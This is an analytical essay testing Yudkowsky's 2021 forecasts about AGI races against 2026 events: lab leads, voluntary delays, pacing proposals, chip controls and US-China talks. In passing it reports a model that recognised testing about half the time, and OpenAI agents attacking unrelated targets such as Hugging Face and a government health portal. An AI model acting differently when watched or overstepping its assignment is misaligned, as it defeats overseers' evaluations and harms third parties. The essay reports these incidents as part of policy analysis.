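Yudkowsky was less accurate about who would lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as dominating the frontier by September 2026. Yudkowsky's sequence omitted OpenAI and included Anthropic only as a possible runner-up. But Google, which owns DeepMind, is not far behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google claims first place for the last of them on an index of coding ability.

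The hobbyists have arrived in the limited sense that they can download and modify a model a few months behind the best, because a company with far more money trained it and gave it away. Giving a model away is the last step on Yudkowsky's scale of publication. Hobbyists can't train such a model themselves, so if those companies stopped releasing models, hobbyists would have only the ones already released.

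The number of groups that can train a leading model is still small, though the exact count depends on the cutoff. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the four biggest laboratories, and Meta and the Chinese developers add several more. Amodei describes "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Each additional developer makes it less likely that all of them will hold back, as the restraint formula showed.

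Expense limits how many groups can train leading models for now, but it is less of a barrier to groups that only want to match what the leaders have already built. Chips improve, and researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. These numbers are only illustrative, but any steady fall means that an agreement among today's leaders will cover a shrinking share of the groups able to match today's models.

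The lag between models may understate the lead time in Yudkowsky's argument, which is about the ability to build AGI. A follower may have caught up partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If the leader stopped, that follower would have no better model to learn from, and might take much longer than four months to make the next advance alone.

Leading laboratories also hold models back. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had kept its model Mythos from release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. Measuring a rival's lag from the release date would miss those four months. If the leader's models are speeding up its own research, a four-month gap could also mean a much larger difference in ability than it once did.

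Theft can erase a lead, because whoever steals a finished model catches up completely, however far behind they were. Even a lead that is longer than the published figures suggest can disappear overnight if security fails, so the companies' security measures matter to Yudkowsky's argument as much as their promises to each other.

### Slowing down alone

Both leading laboratories slowed some of their own work in 2026. In the summer, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls the decision expensive and admirable. It adds that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told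 the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Small-scale internal research continued. Mynavi News reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, many from teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than a hundred others.

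Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security research can go ahead. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build the next one, and thereby slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

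All of these steps depend on the company's own decisions. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see it begin. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and when its security is good enough to continue. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to describe the delay truthfully, but Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

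The restraint was real in at least some respects, but other companies have little reason to match a delay they cannot check. A data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express puts it.

A company with a short lead also risks losing it by delaying. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, which is why Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. A company that did this alone could lose up to two or three months with each generation, enough to use up a three-month lead within two generations. If every leading American company waited, their order might not change, but they could all lose ground to anyone outside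 the rule. A lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers would cover two to six such waits if the Chinese did not slow down too. These losses might be smaller because other research would continue during the wait.

A report summarised by Fudan University reached a similar conclusion about a full pause. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making anyone much safer, so the report proposed that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, under conditions that others could verify.

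The companies have written this reasoning into their commitments. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep.

That may be too harsh, since a conditional promise is a sensible offer from a company that wants to stop but can't safely do so alone. But if every company makes such a promise, they can all keep their word either by slowing down together or by carrying on while each waits for the others. Something besides the promises has to get them to slow down.

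### Slowing down together

The first large collective appeal of 2026 came in July, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to.

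John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that such tools might be needed. Common knowledge requires each person to hold an opinion, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. An engineer who thinks everyone else is happy to race has little reason to suggest stopping. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

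On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked targets unrelated to their assignment, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over much of the internet.

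He set out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

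The other companies responded quickly, and Berkowitz reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the companies had also been privately discussing a new safety body. The heads of the main American laboratories had publicly expressed, within a day of each other, something close to the preference that a participant in the 2021 chat had said builders shared.

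Their statements undermine one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking this preference would not help, that builders did not see the danger. By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies had warned publicly of losing control of AI while still building more capable models. Some may privately think the danger is small. But competition can keep a company building even when its leaders sincerely fear the result, so convincing them of the danger would not be enough to stop them.

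A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models a race between two players and finds four possible situations. Both may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will take advantage, or the leader may pause while the one behind races to catch up. Persuasion is most useful when a player underestimates how bad a catastrophe would be. If both already want to pause but fear being exploited, they need a way to check on each other.

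Embedded evaluators are meant to let a company show that it is keeping its promises without handing its secrets to rivals. But their job conflicts with the closed research Yudkowsky had asked for, since he wanted as few people as possible to know about sensitive work, and evaluators have to see enough of it to notice cheating. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have admitted evaluators but have not given them the full employee-like access the laboratories promised. He thinks this is partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

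Even with better access, the evaluators could not stop a company. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing could still tell other companies that one had broken a promise, which might help companies afraid of being exploited. But the others would then probably go back to racing.

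Agreeing on an actual speed limit was harder because competition law restricts rivals' freedom to agree to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he proposed an exemption from antitrust law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objected that his plan would create a cartel of established companies, because newcomers could not afford to follow the rules. Rules that keep new companies out are bad for competition, but they also limit the number of groups that can build an AGI, which is an advantage given Yudkowsky's argument.

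Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

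The companies' most formal joint act was an accord signed at the White House on 29 September, in which they agreed to police themselves. On 3 December the signatories SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance. These commitments are more definite than the September statements, and outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord is voluntary, and the deadlines do not limit what anyone may train.

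The companies made another round of appeals on 30 November. Amodei published the second part of his essay and said only a law could ensure that everyone complied. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, under which laboratories would prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, noted that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. It also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

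OpenAI's proposal comes closest to what Yudkowsky meant by builders declining to turn their systems up. It would limit how capable the systems could become, whereas a waiting period only limits how quickly they get there. Either kind of limit needs an agreed measurement. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *AI #197*, published in thezvi, reports this suggestion and also names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI was still advancing the frontier while it proposed ways to pace it.

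None of the companies has promised to stop. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and said he wanted to slow down enough to proceed safely. In his September essay he also wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, so he could not see what people would do with the extra time. Yudkowsky had asked much the same question about delay in 2021. Amodei now thinks that people can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

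If Amodei is right about that, a modest agreement among a few companies might be enough, provided it held for the year or two and those behind them did not catch up in the meantime. If alignment takes decades, as Yudkowsky's remarks suggested, the delays of 2026 are far too short to matter. Amodei also objects to a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead while others paused. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

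## Whether governments could stop the development of AGI

By the end of November 2026, heads of leading laboratories were asking governments for rules that would bind every developer. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had said little about governments beyond a few sentences of advice about national security officials, a pessimistic aside about state projects, and half a sentence about nuclear war. He said much more to Richard Ngo later that month, and some of what he said can now be checked against five years of laws and diplomacy.

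### Security officials and state projects

One of Yudkowsky's suggestions for slowing the next competitor was to have national security officials talk to their foreign counterparts. He thought some officials might be "grownups in the room" and explain that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch, but he wasn't sure anyone could do this in real life.

It would be hard to persuade others to accept the comparison with missiles. Leaders who launch missiles expect retaliation and already know what a warhead does, whereas a team that runs stolen code expects an advantage. The warning would also come from the rival whose code was stolen, and that rival has an obvious interest in stopping anyone else from using it. Convincing a foreign spy chief might not be enough, because in Yudkowsky's example French intelligence passes the stolen code to three companies, which would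 also have to believe the warning.

He also doubted that his listeners should attempt it. He could easily see it backfiring, so he asked them to talk with him at length before trying, and he was unsure whether they should invite more attention from national security people at all. He did not explain how it might backfire, but one possibility is that an official who hears that a machine could destroy the world will conclude that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and may decide that his own country should get it first.

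Yudkowsky did not want a government to take over the work either. He expected a state project to be "much more hopeless and much harder to improve upon than Deepmind". He gave no reasons, but one is probably that a few worried researchers could hope to talk to Demis Hassabis and had much less chance of redirecting a ministry. Yet governments have experience with some of what he wanted from DeepMind. They run secret programmes in which people learn only what their own task requires, although Soviet spies still worked inside the Manhattan Project. They can also forbid private competitors to continue, which a company cannot do.

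### Governments willing to go to war

When Yudkowsky said that a handful of major governments could not prevent the disaster, he meant governments "who aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things". His argument therefore does not cover a case in which several nuclear powers decide to destroy any data centre that might train an AGI and accept the risk of war. He did not say in the chat whether they would succeed, and nobody asked him. In 2023 he publicly called for a ban that states would use force to uphold.

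Governments might be able to enforce a ban on AGI by threatening war, without having to start one, if other countries believed the threat. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear war for four decades, and each avoided it partly because it believed the other's threats. But threats do not deter a builder who expects to stay hidden, so the enforcing states would have to be able to find secret projects. They would also have to believe that AGI is dangerous enough to fight over.

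Whether governments can detect AGI development depends largely on how much computing power an AGI needs. What they believe about the danger depends on politics and could change. So the premise that no plausible agreement would hold everyone back is partly a forecast that governments will not become frightened enough in time. In Yudkowsky's stolen-code scenario, an official who really thought that running the code was as bad as launching missiles would have good reason to threaten war to prevent it.

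### The exchange with Richard Ngo

On 14 September Ngo asked Yudkowsky to describe, for readers of the log, how he expected governments to respond to AI. Yudkowsky objected that he had no detailed prediction, but he was sceptical of people who imagined helpful reactions from "some alternate nicer political universe" in which the response to Covid had been completely different. MIRI later summarised his view more categorically, as a prediction that governments won't prepare for AI, coordinate around it or otherwise engage with it competently.

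Yudkowsky took the Cold War as the upper limit of attainable cooperation between governments. The two superpowers installed a direct line between their leaders, and even when they provoked each other, they tried to avoid a full nuclear exchange. He thought modern governments had lost the ability to cooperate this well, and that if the line between Washington and Moscow did not already exist, they could not set one up in a new crisis.

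In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said the most likely outcome was that governments would do nothing, preparing for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He was unsure whether to put this above 50%, but thought it far more probable than any other outcome he could describe as briefly. He did put above 50% the chance that a single government, such as the American or British one, would react in advance no more effectively than it had to the threat of pandemics before 2020. He allowed that two governments might arrange a discussion between cabinet officials.

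If governments did react, he expected them to do exactly the wrong thing in a way nobody could predict. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which he said banned hospitals from using their own Covid tests while the official tests were giving wrong results.

Ngo suggested a different lesson from the same pandemic, that governments might be very willing to restrict a new technology, at colossal expense, to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic. He replied that if governments behaved that way, they would have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or contagious to study it. Ngo said he was pointing out that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic readings, not forecasting the good outcome himself, and asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns.

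Yudkowsky admitted that he had not forecast lockdowns, or even realised they were an option, and had expected Covid to spread unchecked. This is awkward for his case. He had recommended his rule of thumb because someone using it would at least not have been surprised by the failure over testing, yet the largest thing governments did in the pandemic surprised him. He underestimated how drastically states can act, and halting AGI would require drastic action.

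Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about timing. Ngo asked whether the hotline would still be the limit in a world that had seen a century's worth of change in a decade and become ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect such a world to exist. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, though in November he weakened this to a very tentative guess. Nate Soares, who was moderating, thought Ngo expected governments to face the problem after years of upheaval and a few warning shots, meaning accidents that reveal the danger without destroying the world. Yudkowsky expected them to face it "the day after tomorrow".

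Events so far fit Ngo's view on this point better than Yudkowsky's. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities, and governments have had five years to watch AI systems grow more capable and cause increasingly serious incidents. People have not become ten times richer, but politicians have had time to react, so a lack of warning can't fully explain their failure to act.

### How much effort a ban would take

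In late September, Ngo followed up with a scale ranking past problems by how much competent effort governments had put into them. It ran from the bans on chemical and biological weapons, through Covid, nuclear non-proliferation and climate change, to the Apollo programme and the two world wars. Apollo cost about $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak.

He then guessed, with many caveats, how hard some AI policies would be. For the United States and China, keeping every other country from taking the lead in AI might be about as hard as banning chemical and biological weapons. Jointly enforcing a ban on AI systems above some level of autonomy might be as hard as fighting climate change.

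Yudkowsky thought the first estimate was wholly false. In the comments that he and Ngo published with the document, he put the effort required closer to that of the First World War. He argued that people disliked chemical weapons and nobody was making a fortune from the factories, whereas AI is profitable. The United States and China would have to shut down chip plants and computing clusters in many countries that were making money from them, including American allies. Those countries would be especially reluctant to sign a treaty that let the two powers carry on. He compared it to banning modern metal-forging so that nobody else could build better aircraft, and thought it would require credible threats of military action against former allies. He wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to buy significant time, but that the world would end before governments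 came anywhere near that effort.

Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the chemical weapons ban. But he objected to the comparison with metal-forging, which goes on all over the world and costs far less. If AGI needs large amounts of compute, he argued, a ban would be vastly easier because the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain. He also acknowledged that bans can be secretly broken. After agreeing to ban biological weapons, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the United States could not tell for sure that it was doing so.

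The point about chips changed Yudkowsky's mind somewhat. On 4 October he wrote that controlling AI chips might be possible with only a First World War level of cooperation, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. He worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, perhaps with slightly older technology, and that stopping them would mean firing missiles at their factories. Shulman guessed that if the existing capacity disappeared, the world would rebuild it within ten years but not within two, which sounded reasonable to Yudkowsky.

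This exchange gives more information than the chat does about what force could achieve. If the guess is right, states that seized control of chipmaking could delay new advanced chips by two to ten years, at least as long as the longest lead Yudkowsky had allowed in the chat. The delay would not remove chips already in use or stop researchers from finding better algorithms.

Ngo also changed his view, in the opposite direction. He thought it likely that governments and society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid, and possible but unlikely that they would match the effort on climate change. On reflection, he decided that even this fell short of what the policies required, and that he had been too optimistic about governance at the start of the debate.

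### The pandemic as a rehearsal

Thirteen months later, Soares (2022) turned the Covid example into a full argument in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He recalled that in early 2021 he had told people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, because it was a practice run for AI. He argued that if they couldn't get the world to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed millions and cost trillions, they wouldn't get it to coordinate on AI.

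Yudkowsky thought stopping dangerous biological research was ridiculously easier than stopping AGI. Governments often fund the biology laboratories themselves, and he saw little behind the research except half a dozen scientists who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Yet his allies had achieved approximately nothing on the biological problem, despite what he called a valiant effort. Governments still paid for the dangerous research and put no serious money into measures that might help.

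Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only small or imprecise interventions from governments, a view he said he did not understand. The second was that the advisers might have been too junior and would carry more weight after twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but he wanted those who relied on it to explain why sensible voices would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

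Yudkowsky's argument has the right form, since failure at an easy task is evidence about a harder one. But governments sometimes handle difficult problems well after failing at simpler ones, as several readers pointed out in the comments. One listed strong official responses to other threats, including those to the 11 September attacks and the Y2K computer bug, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. This reader thought it mattered whether a threat affects decision-makers personally, does its harm suddenly, and has a ready response. A small research field that few voters had heard of scores badly on all three, but AI might score better.

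Another reader, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, concluded that influence was easy to get and that too few people were trying. Soares had judged the effort after less than two years, but someone with experience of institutional reform said that campaigners outside the movement expect to spend six to ten years on a significant law.

He judged the outcome early, and "approximately nothing" no longer describes it. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. This is far from the global ban Soares had in mind, and the suspension may not last, since the United States lifted a similar funding pause in 2017.

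A defender of Soares replied that Soares was setting a very high bar. Placing much hope in governments would require signs that they could handle AI better than any government has ever handled anything, and their record on Covid contained none. On this view, examples of governments succeeding are irrelevant, because AGI is a harder problem than any they dealt with.

Warning shots may also need an audience prepared to understand them. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that ChatGPT was a revelation to its author only because the author had spent years working out what such a machine would imply. The essay argues that several warning shots have already failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening.

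A clearer warning shot came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Within about two months, the United States and China agreed to tell each other about such incidents. But in the same period, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that they would stay ahead of China.

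### Chips, lockdowns and arms control

The case that governments could stop AGI starts with the plants that make advanced chips, which cost billions of dollars each and are hard to hide from a national government. If AI progress depends on large amounts of computing power, governments could limit it by controlling a small number of these plants. Restricting the manufacture of one product has many precedents, and governments have acted without any modern precedent before, when they ordered or urged roughly half the world's population to stay at home in the spring of 2020.

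The Covid lockdowns show that governments can act fast and accept major disruption once people are dying. They are weaker evidence about whether governments will act before a disaster or keep restrictions in place for decades. Most countries relaxed their measures within two years. Restrictions on making a particular technology have tended to last longer, probably because they inconvenience fewer people, but AI chips now matter to a large part of the economy.

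Arms control has a mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that only a world government could keep nations from building and using the bomb. Several nations built it, but none has used it in war since 1945. The chemical weapons ban has mostly held, partly because, as Shulman noted, the weapons had little military value. The biological weapons ban did not stop the Soviet programme. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and inspectors would have struggled to distinguish the programme's facilities from civilian ones.

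Yudkowsky accepted that the history of nuclear weapons was relevant. A comment under Soares's post quotes him as granting that it helped a great deal that few countries mined uranium, that centrifuges were hard to build outside the most developed countries, and that the great powers did not want the technology to spread. He then asked readers to imagine nuclear bombs that produced more gold the higher they were turned up, until they ignited the atmosphere at some unpredictable setting.

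Yudkowsky said he would have been a lot more cheerful about great powers controlling AGI if three things were true: more powerful AGI did not produce more wealth, AGI depended entirely on hardware so that better software could not make it cheaper, and the button that destroyed the world was clearly labeled. This is his best argument about states because it gives reasons why the nuclear precedent might not hold for AGI. Governments and researchers can also affect these conditions. Better tests could partly show which systems are dangerous. More powerful AI will probably always make more money, but governments have often kept companies from selling profitable things.

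The number of countries also matters. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the world would be vastly safer if only two centralised actors could ever build AGI, though he still put the chance of survival below 50% in that case. By late 2026 there were more than two leading developers, but the American and Chinese governments had legal authority over nearly all of them.

### What governments have done since 2021

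Governments can engage with AI by studying it, testing it, asking companies for information, and discussing it with one another. They restrain frontier development only if they keep somebody from building a more capable system. Engagement can help make restraint possible, because officials have to understand AI before they can limit it. Most of what governments have done about AI since 2021 is engagement.

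Among government policies, American controls on chip exports come closest to restraining AI development. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules repeatedly. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay, traces the policy to the ideas that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware and that the United States should exploit "choke point" technologies on which its rivals depend. Shulman had pointed to the same choke point as a way to make AI safer, but the United States used it to stay ahead of its rivals.

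A rule of 16 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. In a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed.

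The controls may slow Chinese developers and lengthen the American lead, which could give American companies time to be careful if they chose to use it. However, the controls do not slow the leading companies themselves. They also show that a government can restrict a very profitable trade in AI hardware for years over the objections of the firms involved, which is evidence against the most pessimistic views of what states can do.

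The three international AI summits held between November 2023 and February 2025 did not limit what anyone could train. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test these models. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish their safety thresholds. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved towards economic opportunity, and the American and British governments declined to sign the final statement.

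The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also tell a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the Act does not cap how capable a model may be, and an American laboratory could train a model in the United States and use it internally without offering it to Europeans.

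AI safety laws in American states mostly require disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and forbidden the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

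Yudkowsky's most likely scenario was that governments would do nothing in advance. Taken literally, that has not come true. His comparison between how individual governments would handle AGI and how they handled COVID-19 is harder to prove wrong. Before 2020 many countries had pandemic plans, emergency stockpiles and an international health organisation, and the virus still overwhelmed them. A government could likewise pass several AI laws and open a testing institute without reacting any more effectively. Nobody will know how well these preparations work until they are tested, but Yudkowsky was nearly right about the narrower matter of restraint, since no major government has limited how capable an AI system its own companies may build.

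### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and American governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported. Officials described their views on the risks, and China complained about American restrictions. The two governments resumed talks in September 2026, after a change of administration in the US. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the framework they use for trade talks.

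Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*, Trump had written before the summit that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and China felt the same. Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

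The AI incident channel that the US and China have agreed to set up resembles the Cold War hotline, which Yudkowsky had treated as the most one could hope for and as something modern governments could no longer arrange. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff for the job.

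The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, also gave November for the next round. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that it had happened. In a speech around 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun by establishing the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that he described an exchange of methods for testing advanced models as still to come.

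The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but in the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi only called for more communication and coordination on AI's risks. The meeting was the promised exchange if a conversation between presidents counts as one, but no working session of the new dialogue has been publicly confirmed.

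Even the military agreement covers only how armies use AI and does not restrict what laboratories build. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought China was close enough behind the US to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to go further and use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for managing very rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare for checking that both sides follow them.

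## Whether public fear could buy useful time

Governments find it easier to restrict a technology when voters are afraid of it, so public fear might lead to limits on AGI research that diplomats have not secured. One participant in the 2021 chat asked whether it seemed hopeless to push for "a lot of public fear" about AGI research, enough to make every project hard.

Yudkowsky thought public fear might delay AGI by three months or two years, with a great loss of goodwill, but he saw no use in the delay if nobody had solved alignment by the end of it. Even if researchers made a breakthrough, the public might be too frightened to let anyone run the project that could use it. Or people might accept a government project because they thought governments were "the good guys", though he expected such a project to be far worse than DeepMind.

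One anonymous reply said that a lack of public support had probably slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Another accepted that fear might block the useful project, "but not with near 100% chance?"

Yudkowsky said he didn't want to sound dismissive of the whole strategy, but he thought it would backfire unless the public reacted in exactly the way the campaigners wanted. He also couldn't see how it would lead to victory, which made it hard to work out what the campaigners should do. He suspected they supported it just because they felt something had to be done and this was something they could do.

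Yudkowsky thought the genetics example supported his side, because the public had been hostile from the start, nobody had steered its reaction, and that reaction allowed no good uses of the technology while driving the science into other countries. He could imagine opportunistic officials using public fear of AI to argue that their own country must have AGI first. The participant had claimed only that opposition slowed the genetics research, and Yudkowsky did not dispute that.

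### What happened to human genetic modification

Officials steered the public's reaction to some extent. In 1982 an American presidential commission distinguished changes to a patient's body cells, which nobody inherits, from changes to reproductive cells, which pass to later generations. The commission had both technical and social reasons for this, according to *Governing with public engagement*, a history of policy on genome editing. The following year the activist Jeremy Rifkin published a letter against heritable changes, signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians, and a senator entered it in the Congressional Record.

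Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, describe how a National Institutes of Health committee responded. Over lunch on 1 April 1985, three members of its working group drafted a statement that the committee would not "at present" consider proposals for heritable changes, but would consider gene therapy for individual patients. The working group wanted to protect gene therapy from the controversy, and it largely succeeded. Doctors can now treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own blood cells, which most people would consider a good form of human genetic manipulation.

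A later American restriction fits Yudkowsky's description better. Since 2016 Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering any heritable modification. Congress aimed the rule at embryo editing, but Walters and colleagues point out that it also blocked mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on certain diseases. The committee's refusal "at present" also lasted until its role ended in 2019, 34 years after the lunch.

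Opposition has probably delayed embryo editing by several years rather than the full 34, because for most of that time nobody could edit an embryo precisely. CRISPR, the tool that made it practical, dates from 2012, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies only six years later. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that most scientists still consider it premature to try to produce babies from edited embryos. Doubts about safety would have caused some of the delay even if the public had been indifferent.

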